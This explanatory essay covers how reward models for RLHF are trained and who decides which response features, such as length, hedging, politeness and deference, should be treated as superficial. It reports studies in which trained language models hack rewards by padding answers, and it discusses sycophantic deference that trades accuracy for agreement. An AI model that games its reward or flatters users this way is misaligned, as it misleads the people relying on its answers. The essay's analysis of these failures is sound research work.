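# Who decides which features of an AI response are superficial when reward models are trained to ignore them

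## Reward models and what it means to make one ignore a feature

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a score. Developers train it on human or AI judgements about which responses are better, then use its scores to train a language model to write responses that score well. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the release of ChatGPT made it famous. The scores partly determine how long an assistant's responses are, how confident they sound and how readily the assistant agrees with people.

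Developers often find that a reward model gives credit for features they consider irrelevant to quality, and they then train it to ignore them. The most common target is length, and others include hedging (wording such as "I think" or "probably"), politeness, confidence and agreement with the user. Technical papers call these superficial features "spurious" and the quality-relevant features, which should count, "causal". People disagree about which features are superficial, and the judgements the reward model learns from cannot settle the disagreement alone.

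### From comparisons to a score

Nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect comparisons instead. An annotator reads a prompt and two or more responses and records which response is better. These records are the preference data. The method works because, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people and AI judges can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one.

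Much of the later work follows the method OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chose them by a screening test and gave them written instructions. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, which gave between six and 36 pairs per prompt. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They were mostly judging answers to other people's questions, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that contractors could misread what a user wanted.

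The data contains very little of the annotator's reasoning. One annotator may pick response A because it is accurate, another because it is kind, and a third because it is long and looks thorough, but the data is the same in all three cases. Some interfaces offer an eight-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but according to Lambert, developers commonly reduce these ratings to a choice between A and B before training. The chosen response isn't necessarily correct either, since both responses may be wrong.

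To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It ties the probability of a choice to the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose A scores 1.4 and B scores 0.8. The gap is 0.6, e^(−0.6) is about 0.55, and 1/(1 + 0.55) is about 0.65, so the model predicts that annotators will pick A in roughly 65 comparisons out of 100. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gap.

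The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They show it the pairs and adjust its parameters to reduce the loss, which for each pair is −log of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If A scores 0.6 higher than B, the loss is about 0.44 if the annotator chose A and about 1.04 if the annotator chose B. The loss is larger when the annotator chose the response the model scored lower, and reducing it moves the two scores towards the annotator's order. After many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they best predict what annotators choose.

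Reward models predict which response annotators will prefer, whatever the reason for the preference. If annotators pick the longer of two otherwise equal responses 60% of the time, the best fit gives the longer one a reward about 0.4 higher, since sigmoid(0.4) is about 0.6. This is a sound prediction of the annotators' choices.

The last step is training the language model. It writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps it from producing nonsense. The gains can be large. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without this training. They cautioned that the procedure fits a model to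 the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" at large.

### Reward hacking and the wordy answer

An extra 0.4 for length is harmless in a table of predictions, but it does harm once thousands of updates have trained a language model to produce whatever scores well, because adding words is easier than adding knowledge. Raising the reward score without raising the quality it stands for is called reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) ranks exploiting writing style, above all length, as the most common form.

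In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), Li, Lou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, against a standard reward model. Its average answer on one chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (the word fragments in which these models read and write), and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. When they repeated the training with a correction for length, the answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the score reached 92.8, so the higher score did not depend on the extra length. Using a strong language model as the judge does not remove the problem either. In *RLAR* (2026), models trained on GPT-5's judgments wrote answers 30% longer than models trained partly on fixed rules.

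In an older experiment, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length. The researchers grouped responses of similar length and compared scores within each group before and after training. With length held fixed, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on a set of open-ended questions with human judgements, 27% on synthetic dialogues and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange. They then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, up to a target. On the open-ended questions, the resulting model beat its starting point in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained in the ordinary way. AI judges made those comparisons and may themselves favour longer responses, so the result may overstate how well the length-only model did, but it still reflects badly on the reward model.

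Singhal and colleagues concede that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise, since a longer answer can give the reader more information. Calling the growth of answers "hacking" therefore assumes that the extra words were not worth having. Li and colleagues have good evidence for this in their own case, but it does not apply to every long answer. Lambert observes that average users often like longer, complete answers, but also that such answers can merely feel more thorough to someone judging in a hurry. A preference record does not show which of these reasons led someone to choose the longer answer.

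Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that more data of the same sort will not help, because it will contain the same bias. They propose instead to train the reward model so that length, flattery or formatting cannot raise the score when it should not.

### What "ignore" means

The exact notion comes from work on text classifiers that predates the chat assistants. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, had in mind tests of the "poke it and see" kind: change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review and check whether the predicted sentiment moves. Wang and colleagues carry the definition over to reward models. Take a response, and imagine the version of it that would have existed had one named feature been different and all else the same. The reward model is invariant to the feature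 if

score(response with the feature at level z) = score(response with the feature at level z′)

for every response and every pair of levels z and z′. Two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature make up a counterfactual pair. For an invariant reward model the gap within such a pair is zero, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives each version a probability of one half. Training then has no direct reason to favour either version, and the starting model's habits, along with whatever else the score rewards, decide which one users get.

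The definition applies to each response separately, so a reward model that gives long and short responses the same average score can still fail it on every pair. It also allows long responses to score higher than short ones, if the difference is due to the facts in them rather than their length.

Making a model ignore a feature becomes a problem when that feature also produces something useful. Veitch and colleagues describe a customer whose enthusiasm leads them to write a longer and more detailed review, which other shoppers find more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to enthusiasm must also disregard the detail that the enthusiasm produced. Much therefore depends on what "all else the same" covers.

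Penalising a feature is different from making a reward model ignore it. A length penalty subtracts an amount from the score that grows with length. *CoLD* (2025), a method for reward models that grade the steps of mathematical solutions, includes such a penalty and acknowledges that it makes the reward depend explicitly on length. A penalty makes the reward model invariant to length only if it exactly cancels the model's existing bias, and reward models do not always favour longer responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five reward models scored a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. One model was far more accurate when the correct solution was verbose than when it was concise (84% against 50%). The other four were less accurate when the correct solution was verbose, with one falling from 81% to 56%. A length penalty would strengthen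 those four models' existing bias towards concise solutions.

Controlling for a feature in an evaluation leaves the reward model and the responses unchanged and adjusts the rankings afterwards. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which one language model judges whether another's answers beat a fixed set of reference answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. They fitted a regression with separate terms for the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then set the length term to zero and recomputed the win rates. The win rates then ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the ranking of models came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, later controlled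 its own scores for length and for counts of headers, bold text and lists. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also controls for loading time, which is not a feature of the text.

Penalizing a feature treats less of it as better, while making a reward model invariant to the feature treats the amount as irrelevant. Statistical control also treats the amount as irrelevant, but a mistake there does less harm because it distorts a ranking without changing the assistant's behaviour, unless someone trains the assistant to do well in that ranking.

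### One answer in several versions

An example shows how much "all else the same" requires. A user asks whether a common painkiller is safe with their blood pressure tablets, and mentions having taken the two together before without trouble. The example assumes that the painkiller can raise blood pressure and can weaken some, but not all, blood pressure tablets, and that regular use matters more than a single dose. The assistant does not know which tablets the user takes.

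| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain | Not for regular use. This painkiller can raise blood pressure and can weaken some blood pressure tablets. Check with a pharmacist first. |
| Padded | Many people wonder how their medicines fit together, and blood pressure is an important part of health. (The plain answer follows.) It is always wise to think about how medicines combine. |
| Detailed | (The plain answer, and then:) The risk is higher if you have kidney disease. Ask the pharmacist which other painkillers would suit you. |
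| Hedged | I think this painkiller might raise blood pressure, and it could possibly weaken some blood pressure tablets. It is probably best to check with a pharmacist. |
| Confident | No. This painkiller raises blood pressure and will weaken your tablets. Check with a pharmacist first. |
| Polite | Thank you for asking about this. (The plain answer follows.) I hope that helps, and I wish you well. |
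| Deferential | You have taken the two together before and know how you felt, so this is your call. The painkiller can raise blood pressure and can weaken some tablets, if you would like to check with a pharmacist. |

The padded version gives the reader the same answer but takes a few seconds longer to read. The detailed version gives a different answer, and it includes what matters most to a reader with kidney disease. Both versions are longer, so counting tokens does not distinguish them. Shortening a response is also difficult, because whoever cuts it to half its length has to choose what to leave out. Wang and colleagues admit that it is very hard to make a 50-token counterpart of a 100-token response, which is why their method works from statistical patterns across many responses.

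The hedged version includes every fact but weakens all of them. The effect on blood pressure is real, so "I think" and "might" express a doubt that the evidence does not support, and a reader in a hurry may conclude that there is little to worry about. But stripping out cautious words is no safer as a policy. Without "can" and "some", the plain answer becomes very like the confident version, and this user would read that the painkiller will weaken these tablets, which nobody in the conversation knows.

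Real pairs of responses seldom differ only in politeness, so it is a harder case than it looks when the thanks and good wishes leave the medical content unchanged. To illustrate style, Lambert compares a blunt reply and a warm reply to somebody panicking about a presentation. The blunt reply recommends several run-throughs and some sleep, while the warm one recommends a single run-through, choosing one or two main points, and rest. Because the advice differs as well as the tone, an annotator who prefers the warm reply may be responding to either.

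The deferential version keeps the facts but turns a recommendation into an option. Some readers will feel that it treats them as adults, while others who were hoping for permission will read it as permission. If the answer went further and said "you're right, it's fine", it would be sycophancy, which is deference that pleases the user but sacrifices accuracy or the user's own interests. It is not obvious exactly what wording makes deference sycophantic.

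A reward model invariant to length, hedging, confidence, politeness and deference would have to give the same score to two versions of a response, even if one could send a person to the pharmacist and the other could send the same person back to the medicine cabinet. That may well be right for some of these features, but the mathematics doesn't determine which, and those who developed it are fairly open about this. Veitch and colleagues describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and leave the decision to each analyst and each use. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, assume that true quality depends only on attributes such as factuality and relevance, and have a language model list those attributes. Wang and colleagues promise a reward model that learns "true" causality, and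 explain in a footnote that "true" means what the user believes to be true. Making a reward model invariant to a feature therefore presupposes that someone has judged that the feature doesn't matter.

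## What makes a feature of a response superficial

The case for training a reward model to ignore a feature takes much the same form whether the feature is length, hedging or flattery. In steps, it runs:

1. The feature goes along with preference: annotators tend to choose responses that have more of it.
2. The feature does not itself make a response better.
3. A reward model should give credit only for what makes a response better.
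4. The reward model should therefore ignore the feature.

Anyone with the preference data can check by counting whether a feature correlates with preference. Few people would dispute that a reward model should track only quality, since a language model trained on anything else would learn to produce something other than good responses. It follows that the reward model should ignore the feature, provided that the feature itself adds nothing to quality. The dispute is over that premise, and the correlation doesn't support it, because accuracy also correlates with preference and nobody proposes that reward models ignore accuracy.

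Srivastava and colleagues assume that some features, such as length and formatting, have no bearing on true reward. They also assume that with different annotators, or a different language model generating the answers, the link between causal attributes and reward would stay the same, while correlations involving the other features might change. They tested neither assumption, and it is hard to see how preference data could test the first.

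The word "itself" is easier to defend for length than for tone. In the painkiller example, the detailed version is longer than the plain one and better for a reader with kidney disease, but a defender of the premise can reply that the warning helps that reader and the added length is incidental. That reply doesn't work for "this is your call", because those words are the deference, and any good or harm they do a reader comes from it.

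### Four grounds for calling a correlation spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation comes from coincidence or from a third factor that influences both variables. For example, the height of the tides and the brightness of the night sky rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely. Eisenstein (2022) observed in *Informativeness and Invariance* that they often don't define it formally.

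*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) examines what researchers mean by "spurious correlation". Bell and Wang searched an index of research papers for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers. From a random sample of 200, they kept the 49 that were relevant and of reasonable quality, then added 16 that appeared often in the bibliographies. They each coded these 65 papers separately, then agreed on a set of categories. With a research assistant, they applied the categories to the remaining 513 papers, kept 222 of them, and did not need to add a category. The review covered 287 papers in total.

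| Ground for calling a correlation spurious | Papers (of 287) |
|---|---|
| Generalisability: it does not hold on unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance: it has no bearing on the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness: relying on it does social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness: a person doing the task would not use it | 53 (18%) |
| A causal definition | 12 (4%) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one paper could be counted under several grounds. The study covers what researchers write, which may differ from how they reason in practice. Its examples are mostly image and text classifiers, so the percentages may not apply to reward models. Papers on reward models use a lot of causal language, but that doesn't necessarily mean anyone has established the causes by experiment.

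All four complaints can apply to a single failure. Bell and Wang describe a model for diagnosing pneumonia that had learned to detect a metal token, which technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray and which sits in a slightly different position at each hospital. The token has no bearing on the lungs, it predicts pneumonia poorly at a new hospital, no doctor would use it, and the resulting errors could hurt patients. When all four complaints apply, nobody needs to say which one they mean, but in the painkiller example only some of them do.

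Relevance depends on the task. The thanks and good wishes in the polite version are irrelevant if the assistant's task is to state whether two medicines are safe together, but they may be relevant if the task is to get a worried person to do the safe thing, because people may take advice more readily from a source that seems kind. Bell and Wang complain that papers appeal to relevance without defining it. Their example is a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, in which an angler poses proudly with a catch. The label is "tench", a kind of fish, so only the fish is relevant to a classifier, though the photographer was probably more interested in the angler.

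Politeness may generalise well, since people who ask about medicines may like a polite answer as reliably as people who ask about tax or cookery. Hedging could generalise less well, because careful writers hedge where the evidence is mixed, but on a settled question "I think" often comes from a writer who does not know. No correlation holds in every conceivable set of data, so somebody has to choose which data count, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely say which they chose. Reward models complicate this choice because the language model in training produces the new data. Once it pads its answers to raise the score, length will no longer indicate content as well as it did when people recorded their preferences.

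If the standard is human-likeness, a reward model should use whatever human judges use, and human judges do respond to warmth and apparent thoroughness. But it is hard to decide which humans the model should copy. A pharmacist comparing the plain and confident versions would notice that "can weaken some" had become "will weaken your", while a frightened patient might notice only that the confident version sounds surer. Bell and Wang add that developers often want a system that avoids human errors, in which case human-likeness is the wrong aim.

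The worry about harm applies most to the deferential version. A designer who has that worry should want the reward model to penalize deference, because ignoring it would do nothing to discourage the dangerous answer.

A designer who defines the task narrowly and appeals to relevance will therefore train the reward model to ignore politeness, while one who appeals to generalisability or human-likeness will keep rewarding it. A designer who appeals to human-likeness will reward deference, while one who appeals to harm will stop rewarding it. Srivastava and colleagues assume both relevance and stability, but a feature can have one without the other. For example, annotators everywhere might enjoy being thanked but disagree about how much a small factual slip matters.

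### A formal definition

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a paper on how removing one bias can push a language model towards another, offer a definition that does not mention any of the four grounds. It needs a list of features, such as length, politeness, hedging and sycophancy, and a body of prompts and responses on which to measure them. A feature on the list is spurious if

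E[true reward | prompt, other features, this feature] = E[true reward | prompt, other features],

where E[ · | · ] stands for the average of the first thing given the others. In words, once somebody knows the prompt and everything else on the list, learning the level of this feature tells them nothing more about how good the response is on average. Every other feature is "structurally relevant". Being spurious is thus a fact about true reward, whereas invariance is a fact about the score that the reward model gives. In these terms, the standard argument recommends a score that is invariant to the spurious features.

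Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on which other features are on the list. Suppose that true reward is the number of useful facts in a response, and that longer responses usually contain more of them. If the list contains only length and politeness, length is structurally relevant, because longer responses have a higher average reward than equally polite shorter ones. If the number of useful facts is added to the list, length becomes spurious even though the responses and readers haven't changed, because longer responses are no better than shorter ones with the same number of facts.

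The definition also requires that, for each feature, there are possible responses that differ in that feature and match in all the others. Otherwise the other features determine it, so learning its level adds no information, and it counts as spurious for that reason alone. Lamparth and colleagues give the example of exclamation marks. A long and a short answer can easily have the same number of them, but a very short answer has little room for more, so a writer can't always change the number while keeping the length fixed. Where the condition fails, they advise treating the division into spurious and relevant features as an approximation.

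The largest gap in the definition is that it takes true reward as given. A designer who already has a view of what makes a response good can use the definition to sort features, but cannot derive that view from the definition. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that preference data does not fully reveal which features are superficial. They also note that anyone who targets a feature for removal is declaring it spurious, whether or not the data could show that it is.

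### Why preference data cannot settle the question

Several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) points out that this remains true even with infinite data. A toy set of four pairs shows how this can happen with length. Suppose annotators compare answers to medical questions, and each fact takes 20 words to state.

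| Pair | Response A | Response B | Annotators choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 words, 3 facts | 40 words, 2 facts | 62% |
| 2 | 80 words, 4 facts | 40 words, 2 facts | 73% |
| 3 | 80 words, 4 facts | 20 words, 1 fact | 82% |
| 4 | 120 words, 6 facts | 40 words, 2 facts | 88% |

Suppose a reward function gives 0.5 points per fact and nothing for length. In pair 1 it scores A at 1.5 and B at 1.0, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from this gap of 0.5 that 62% of annotators will choose A. A second function that gives 0.025 points per word and nothing for facts also scores A at 1.5 (60 × 0.025) and B at 1.0 (40 × 0.025). The two functions give the same score to every response in the table, so they make the same predictions and have the same loss. Any weighted average of the two also has the same loss, for instance 0.25 points per fact plus 0.0125 per word.

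Having a million more annotators judge the same pairs would make the percentages more precise, but it wouldn't settle which function to use. The choice greatly affects the assistant, because a language model trained on the word-counting function can raise its score by adding any twenty words, while one trained on the fact-counting function has to add another fact.

The formal definition does not help here because length and the number of facts determine each other in this set, so the variety condition fails. A designer who applied the definition anyway would conclude that both length and information are spurious.

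A fifth pair could separate the two functions if both answers had two facts but one had 80 words and the other 40. The fact-counting function predicts an even split, while the word-counting function predicts that 73% will choose the longer answer. The padded and plain versions of the painkiller answer would make such a pair. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) states the general requirement, which statisticians call positivity, that every combination of features must have some chance of appearing in the data. If two features are perfectly correlated, their effects can't be separated. The paper notes that answers are rarely both complete and succinct, since completeness tends to need elaboration, so ordinary data has few of the pairs that would help.

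Milder correlations also make reward models less accurate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public dataset that scores each response for truthfulness and instruction-following. Across the full dataset, the two scores have a correlation of 0.63. They generated preferences with a rule that gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness, so they knew what a reward model should learn. They then trained reward models on sets with different correlations between the scores and tested them on responses where the correlation was reversed. Accuracy on these responses was 64.5% when the training set had no correlation and 57.8% when the correlation was 0.9. Accuracy on responses like those in the training set changed little (69.3% against 67.6%), so an ordinary test would have missed most of the decline.

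Who asked the question also matters. In another of their examples, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. Jargon will then be associated with approval in the data, which will contain little evidence of how a patient would take the same answer. To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated two groups of annotators, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, all three reward models they tried predicted a group's judgments of the other kind with just under 55% accuracy, little better than chance. They recommend that developers deliberately vary features when collecting preferences and rely less on whatever users happen to type.

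Such data would show what sways annotators, but not whether those features are superficial. Suppose a designer collects the fifth pair and 73% of annotators choose the padded answer. Length itself evidently sways them. A designer who thinks length is superficial will call this a mistake by the annotators, while an opponent will take it as evidence that people value length, and both can accept the same data. The general reason, which Gabriel (2020) gives in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, is that people can be mistaken in what they do and what they believe, so studying their choices cannot by itself establish what an AI system ought to do.

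### Features that matter in part

Some features cannot be classed as simply superficial or not, as the standard argument requires. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that researchers have used "spurious" for two different situations. In a film review, the director's name is irrelevant to whether the review is favourable, since replacing "Spielberg" with another name leaves the verdict the same. The word "not" may also be correlated with unfavourable reviews, and a classifier would be wrong to call every review containing it unfavourable. But a classifier that ignores "not" entirely will confuse "good" with "not good".

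Joshi and colleagues express the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. The director's name scores low on both, while "not" can score high on necessity but scores low on sufficiency. They define a feature as spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient, and concede that, read strictly, this definition makes every feature in language spurious, because context can change any feature's effect. They also found that methods that erase a feature from a model's internal representation work for irrelevant features, but that performance fell significantly when they erased necessary ones.

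Like "not", the cautious words "can" and "some" in the plain painkiller answer affect whether it is true. Removing them makes a true statement false for some readers, but adding them to a bad answer does not make it good. A reward model would therefore score answers badly if it were trained to ignore these words or to reward caution in general.

Lamparth and colleagues treat length as the standard case of partial relevance. It contributes directly by making a response more comprehensive, but it also correlates with hedging, sycophancy and padding. Suppose somebody adds 40 words to the painkiller answer from the toy set. Twenty of them warn about kidney disease and add 0.5 points on the set's scale. The other twenty are padding, which wastes the reader's time and lowers the answer's value by 0.1 points. The answer improves by 0.4 points, or 0.01 per added word. A designer who considers length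 superficial sets the value of a word at zero, and one who thinks it matters might set it at 0.01. Neither figure is right for any of the added words, since those in the warning are worth 0.025 points each and those in the padding are worth -0.005.

The right length also varies with the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar sketch a reward that depends on the squared distance between a response's conciseness and the best level for the task, which is higher for summaries than for creative writing. One more sentence could then improve a story but make a summary worse, so whether length matters depends on the task and on how long the response already is.

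A designer might list completeness as a separate feature, so that "length" refers only to the words left over. This works in principle, but somebody has to measure completeness by deciding which facts the reader needed, and the assistant in the example does not know whether the user has kidney disease. Lamparth and colleagues keep the two-way division because most existing methods act on whole features, and they describe it as the best two-way summary of a continuous range.

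### What "true quality" refers to

The standard argument and the formal definition both depend on a notion of true quality, and people mean at least four things by it. The deferential answer about the painkiller opens by giving how the user felt last time as a reason to leave the decision to them. Whether that opening counts as superficial depends on which meaning of true quality is used. Suppose the painkiller can raise blood pressure without the person feeling anything.

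Quality might be whatever the annotator prefers now. Preference data measures this most directly, and the designer doesn't have to second-guess annotators. If they like a deferential opening, then the opening makes the response better. Under this definition, the standard argument nearly refutes itself, because any feature that still sways annotators when everything else is held constant is part of quality. A feature could be superficial only if its correlation with their preferences disappears under that test.

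Present preferences may not deserve such authority. Gabriel points out that people want things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or short-sightedness, that they sometimes want to restrict or hurt others, and that people in poor circumstances learn to want less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal by their choices are not a sufficient guide. In the painkiller example, the annotator may not even take blood pressure tablets. The strongest objection comes from *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which argues that interaction partly creates preferences. If so, a standard of satisfying preferences cannot distinguish an assistant that respects people from one that has taught them to want what it provides. Users who have spent a year with a deferential assistant may come to expect deference, and they will then favor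 it in the next round of preference data.

People's preferences depend on their current understanding of their options, as *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) observes, and that understanding can be wrong. An obvious fix is to ask what the person would prefer if they were rational and informed. A user who knew that feeling well is not a reliable sign of normal blood pressure would probably choose the plain recommendation, so by this test the deferential opening counts against the response.

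A user who knew everything about the two medicines, however, would not need an answer. The philosopher Peter Railton's account of a person's good avoids this problem. As Zhuang (2025) sets it out in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to desire it, so the informed self chooses for someone who lacks the information. Zhuang doubts that the analysis can achieve everything Railton wanted. Other critics suspect that philosophers who idealise desires in this way keep adding conditions until they get the answers they already found plausible.

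That suspicion is serious for reward models because nobody can consult the informed user. A designer or an AI judge has to imagine one, and may well imagine somebody who shares their own taste in answers. Gabriel also raises a difficulty he traces to David Hume, that someone with full information and sound reasoning could still have any aim, including a self-destructive one. An informed user might still prefer to run the risk, or might like to hear that the decision is theirs.

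Perhaps quality is what serves the user's interests, even if the user would choose something else. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, explains prudential value as what is good for a particular person, as distinct from what is morally good. It is the kind of value people seek for others when they try to benefit them. This account overlaps with the previous one, since Railton (2003), in *Facts and Values*, uses informed desire to explain what a person's or a group's non-moral good consists in. Others prefer a list of goods, and Gabriel's includes health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth.

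On this account, whether the deferential opening makes the response better or worse depends on what patients do after reading it. The opening makes the response worse if it makes them less likely to see a pharmacist, but may make it better if they go anyway and feel more respected. Preference data does not record this, because annotators choose between responses and nobody follows up with the patients.

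Gabriel objects to relying on interests because different people's interests can conflict, and because a person is not entitled to everything that would benefit them. When an assistant is answering one user about their own health, paternalism is the more pressing worry. The confident version overstates the danger, and might get more people to a pharmacist because it does. If only outcomes for the user matter, the exaggeration is an improvement. A defender of relying on interests can reply that autonomy is one of the user's interests and that misleading people damages it, but then somebody has to weigh autonomy against health, and people weigh them differently.

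The last of the four accounts uses a standard that does not depend on the user, usually accuracy. Every factual statement about the medicines is true in both the plain and the deferential versions. If accuracy covers only those statements, the deferential opening makes no difference, and the reward model should ignore it. No other account clearly makes deference superficial. But if accuracy also covers what a reader will come to believe, the opening is a fault, because it implies that feeling well is evidence of safety.

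Accuracy is also not enough to determine which features are superficial. A list of every known interaction between medicines could be as accurate as the plain answer but of little use to the person who asked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a richer standard, the norms appropriate to a role. It describes a good assistant as one who does not presume to know what the person wants, respects their autonomy when a choice is hard, and understands that their values can take priority over an immediate request.

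Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that annotators already apply standards of this sort. A developer who asks which response is more truthful, or follows the instructions better, is asking how good each response is of its kind, and the answer need not match what the annotator would personally like to receive. This is the best support for the argument from standards, because people can apply a standard badly. A liking for long answers can therefore be a plain error and need not count as a value that the designer is overriding. The argument's weakness is that people disagree about the standard. For example, one account of the assistant's role could treat saying "This is your call" as courteous, while another could treat it as a failure of duty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer no definitive account of a good assistant, and they expect society to decide on one collectively.

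A designer can use more than one account. Gabriel favours principles that can combine a person's wishes with objective constraints, as John Stuart Mill's harm principle does by leaving people free to do as they like unless they harm others. For the painkiller question, a designer might first rule out the confident version as inaccurate and then use the user's preferences to choose among the rest. Politeness would then count, though never enough to make up for a falsehood, whereas a reward model that is invariant to politeness could not count it at all.

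## How training methods build in the judgement that a feature does not matter

Every method for training a reward model to follow a designer's view of quality includes an instruction about which differences between responses should count. This instruction can be a measurement, a label, a prompt or a rule for shuffling data. Researchers often say the resulting model has learned the causes of quality, which makes it easy to overlook who gave the instruction and what evidence they had for it.

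### Penalising a feature that researchers have named

The most direct approach is to choose a feature, measure it in every response and penalise any dependence on it. In the method of Wang and colleagues, the input is ordinary preference data plus the measurement. If the feature is length, they sort the responses into bins from short to long. During training they compare the scores in each bin with the scores in every other bin, and add the differences to the usual loss:

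total loss = preference loss + λ × (sum of the distances between bins)

The distance is a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. It is zero if the scores in two bins have the same distribution, and it grows as the distributions become more different. Developers can use the resulting reward model like any other. The researchers judge that the feature does not matter when they choose what to measure. They make a further judgement when they set λ, which determines how much accuracy in predicting annotators' choices they will give up to remove the feature's influence on the scores.

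Invariance concerns imagined versions of a single response, whereas the bins contain different real responses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, under their causal assumptions, an invariant reward model must give scores that are statistically independent of length, but that independent scores do not guarantee invariance.

The penalty causes more trouble when length and content go together, as they did in the toy set of medical answers, where each fact took 20 words. A reward function that gives 0.5 points per fact and nothing for length awards an average of 2.33 points to the three answers of 80 words or more and 1.0 to the five shorter ones. The penalty would still count the difference between the bins as dependence on length, and the reward model could reduce the penalty only by giving less credit for facts.

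Wang and colleagues also tested their method on what they call sycophancy. Each prompt asked a question and gave the user's guess at the answer, adding that the user was "really not sure". They put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred response 80% of the time and in front of the rejected response 20% of the time. A language model trained with an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 92.7% of test prompts. The penalty cut this to 62.6%, and a variant that compares preferred responses only with preferred ones, and rejected with rejected, cut it to 19.8%.

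The method can clearly remove a planted phrase. But in every one of these prompts the user's suggested answer was correct, so "Yes, you are right" was true, and an unsure user may well want to hear it. The phrase therefore sacrifices neither accuracy nor the user's interests, and the experiment measures how well the method suppresses agreement with people who are right. It cannot show whether the reward model would still give credit for accurate agreement.

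The same penalty works on very different features. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took 35,567 examples that mentioned demographic characteristics, grouped those characteristics into 60 bins and penalised differences between the bins. They then asked the trained models to make decisions such as whether a patient of a given age, race and gender should have priority for a kidney transplant. The average effect of the demographic details fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.058 with the penalised one. Few people would object to treating demographic details as irrelevant here. The calculation is the same when the bins contain word counts, so any reason to consider one use better justified than the other has to come from elsewhere.

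*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, ODIN (2024), which splits the reward into a quality score and a length score. Training pushes the length score to track the number of words and the quality score to be unrelated to it. Developers then discard the length score and train the language model on the quality score alone. "Quality" here means whatever helps to predict preferences once length has been removed, so calling the score "quality" means assuming that length is not part of quality.

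Developers can also correct for length after training, without changing the reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) treats each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. The method estimates the average score at each length from a large batch of scored responses. To compare two responses, it takes the difference between their scores and subtracts the difference between the averages for their lengths. Suppose responses of about 300 words average 1.6 and responses of about 100 words average 1.0, a difference of 0.6. If a 300-word response scores 1.9 and a 100-word response to the same prompt scores 1.5, the longer one leads by 0.4. Subtracting 0.6 leaves −0.2, so the shorter one ranks higher.

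This procedure is correct only if the whole 0.6 is bias. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the true difference in quality between responses of any two lengths averages zero. That is a stronger claim than the premise that length itself does not make a response better. If longer responses contain more useful facts on average, part of the 0.6 reflects a real difference in quality.

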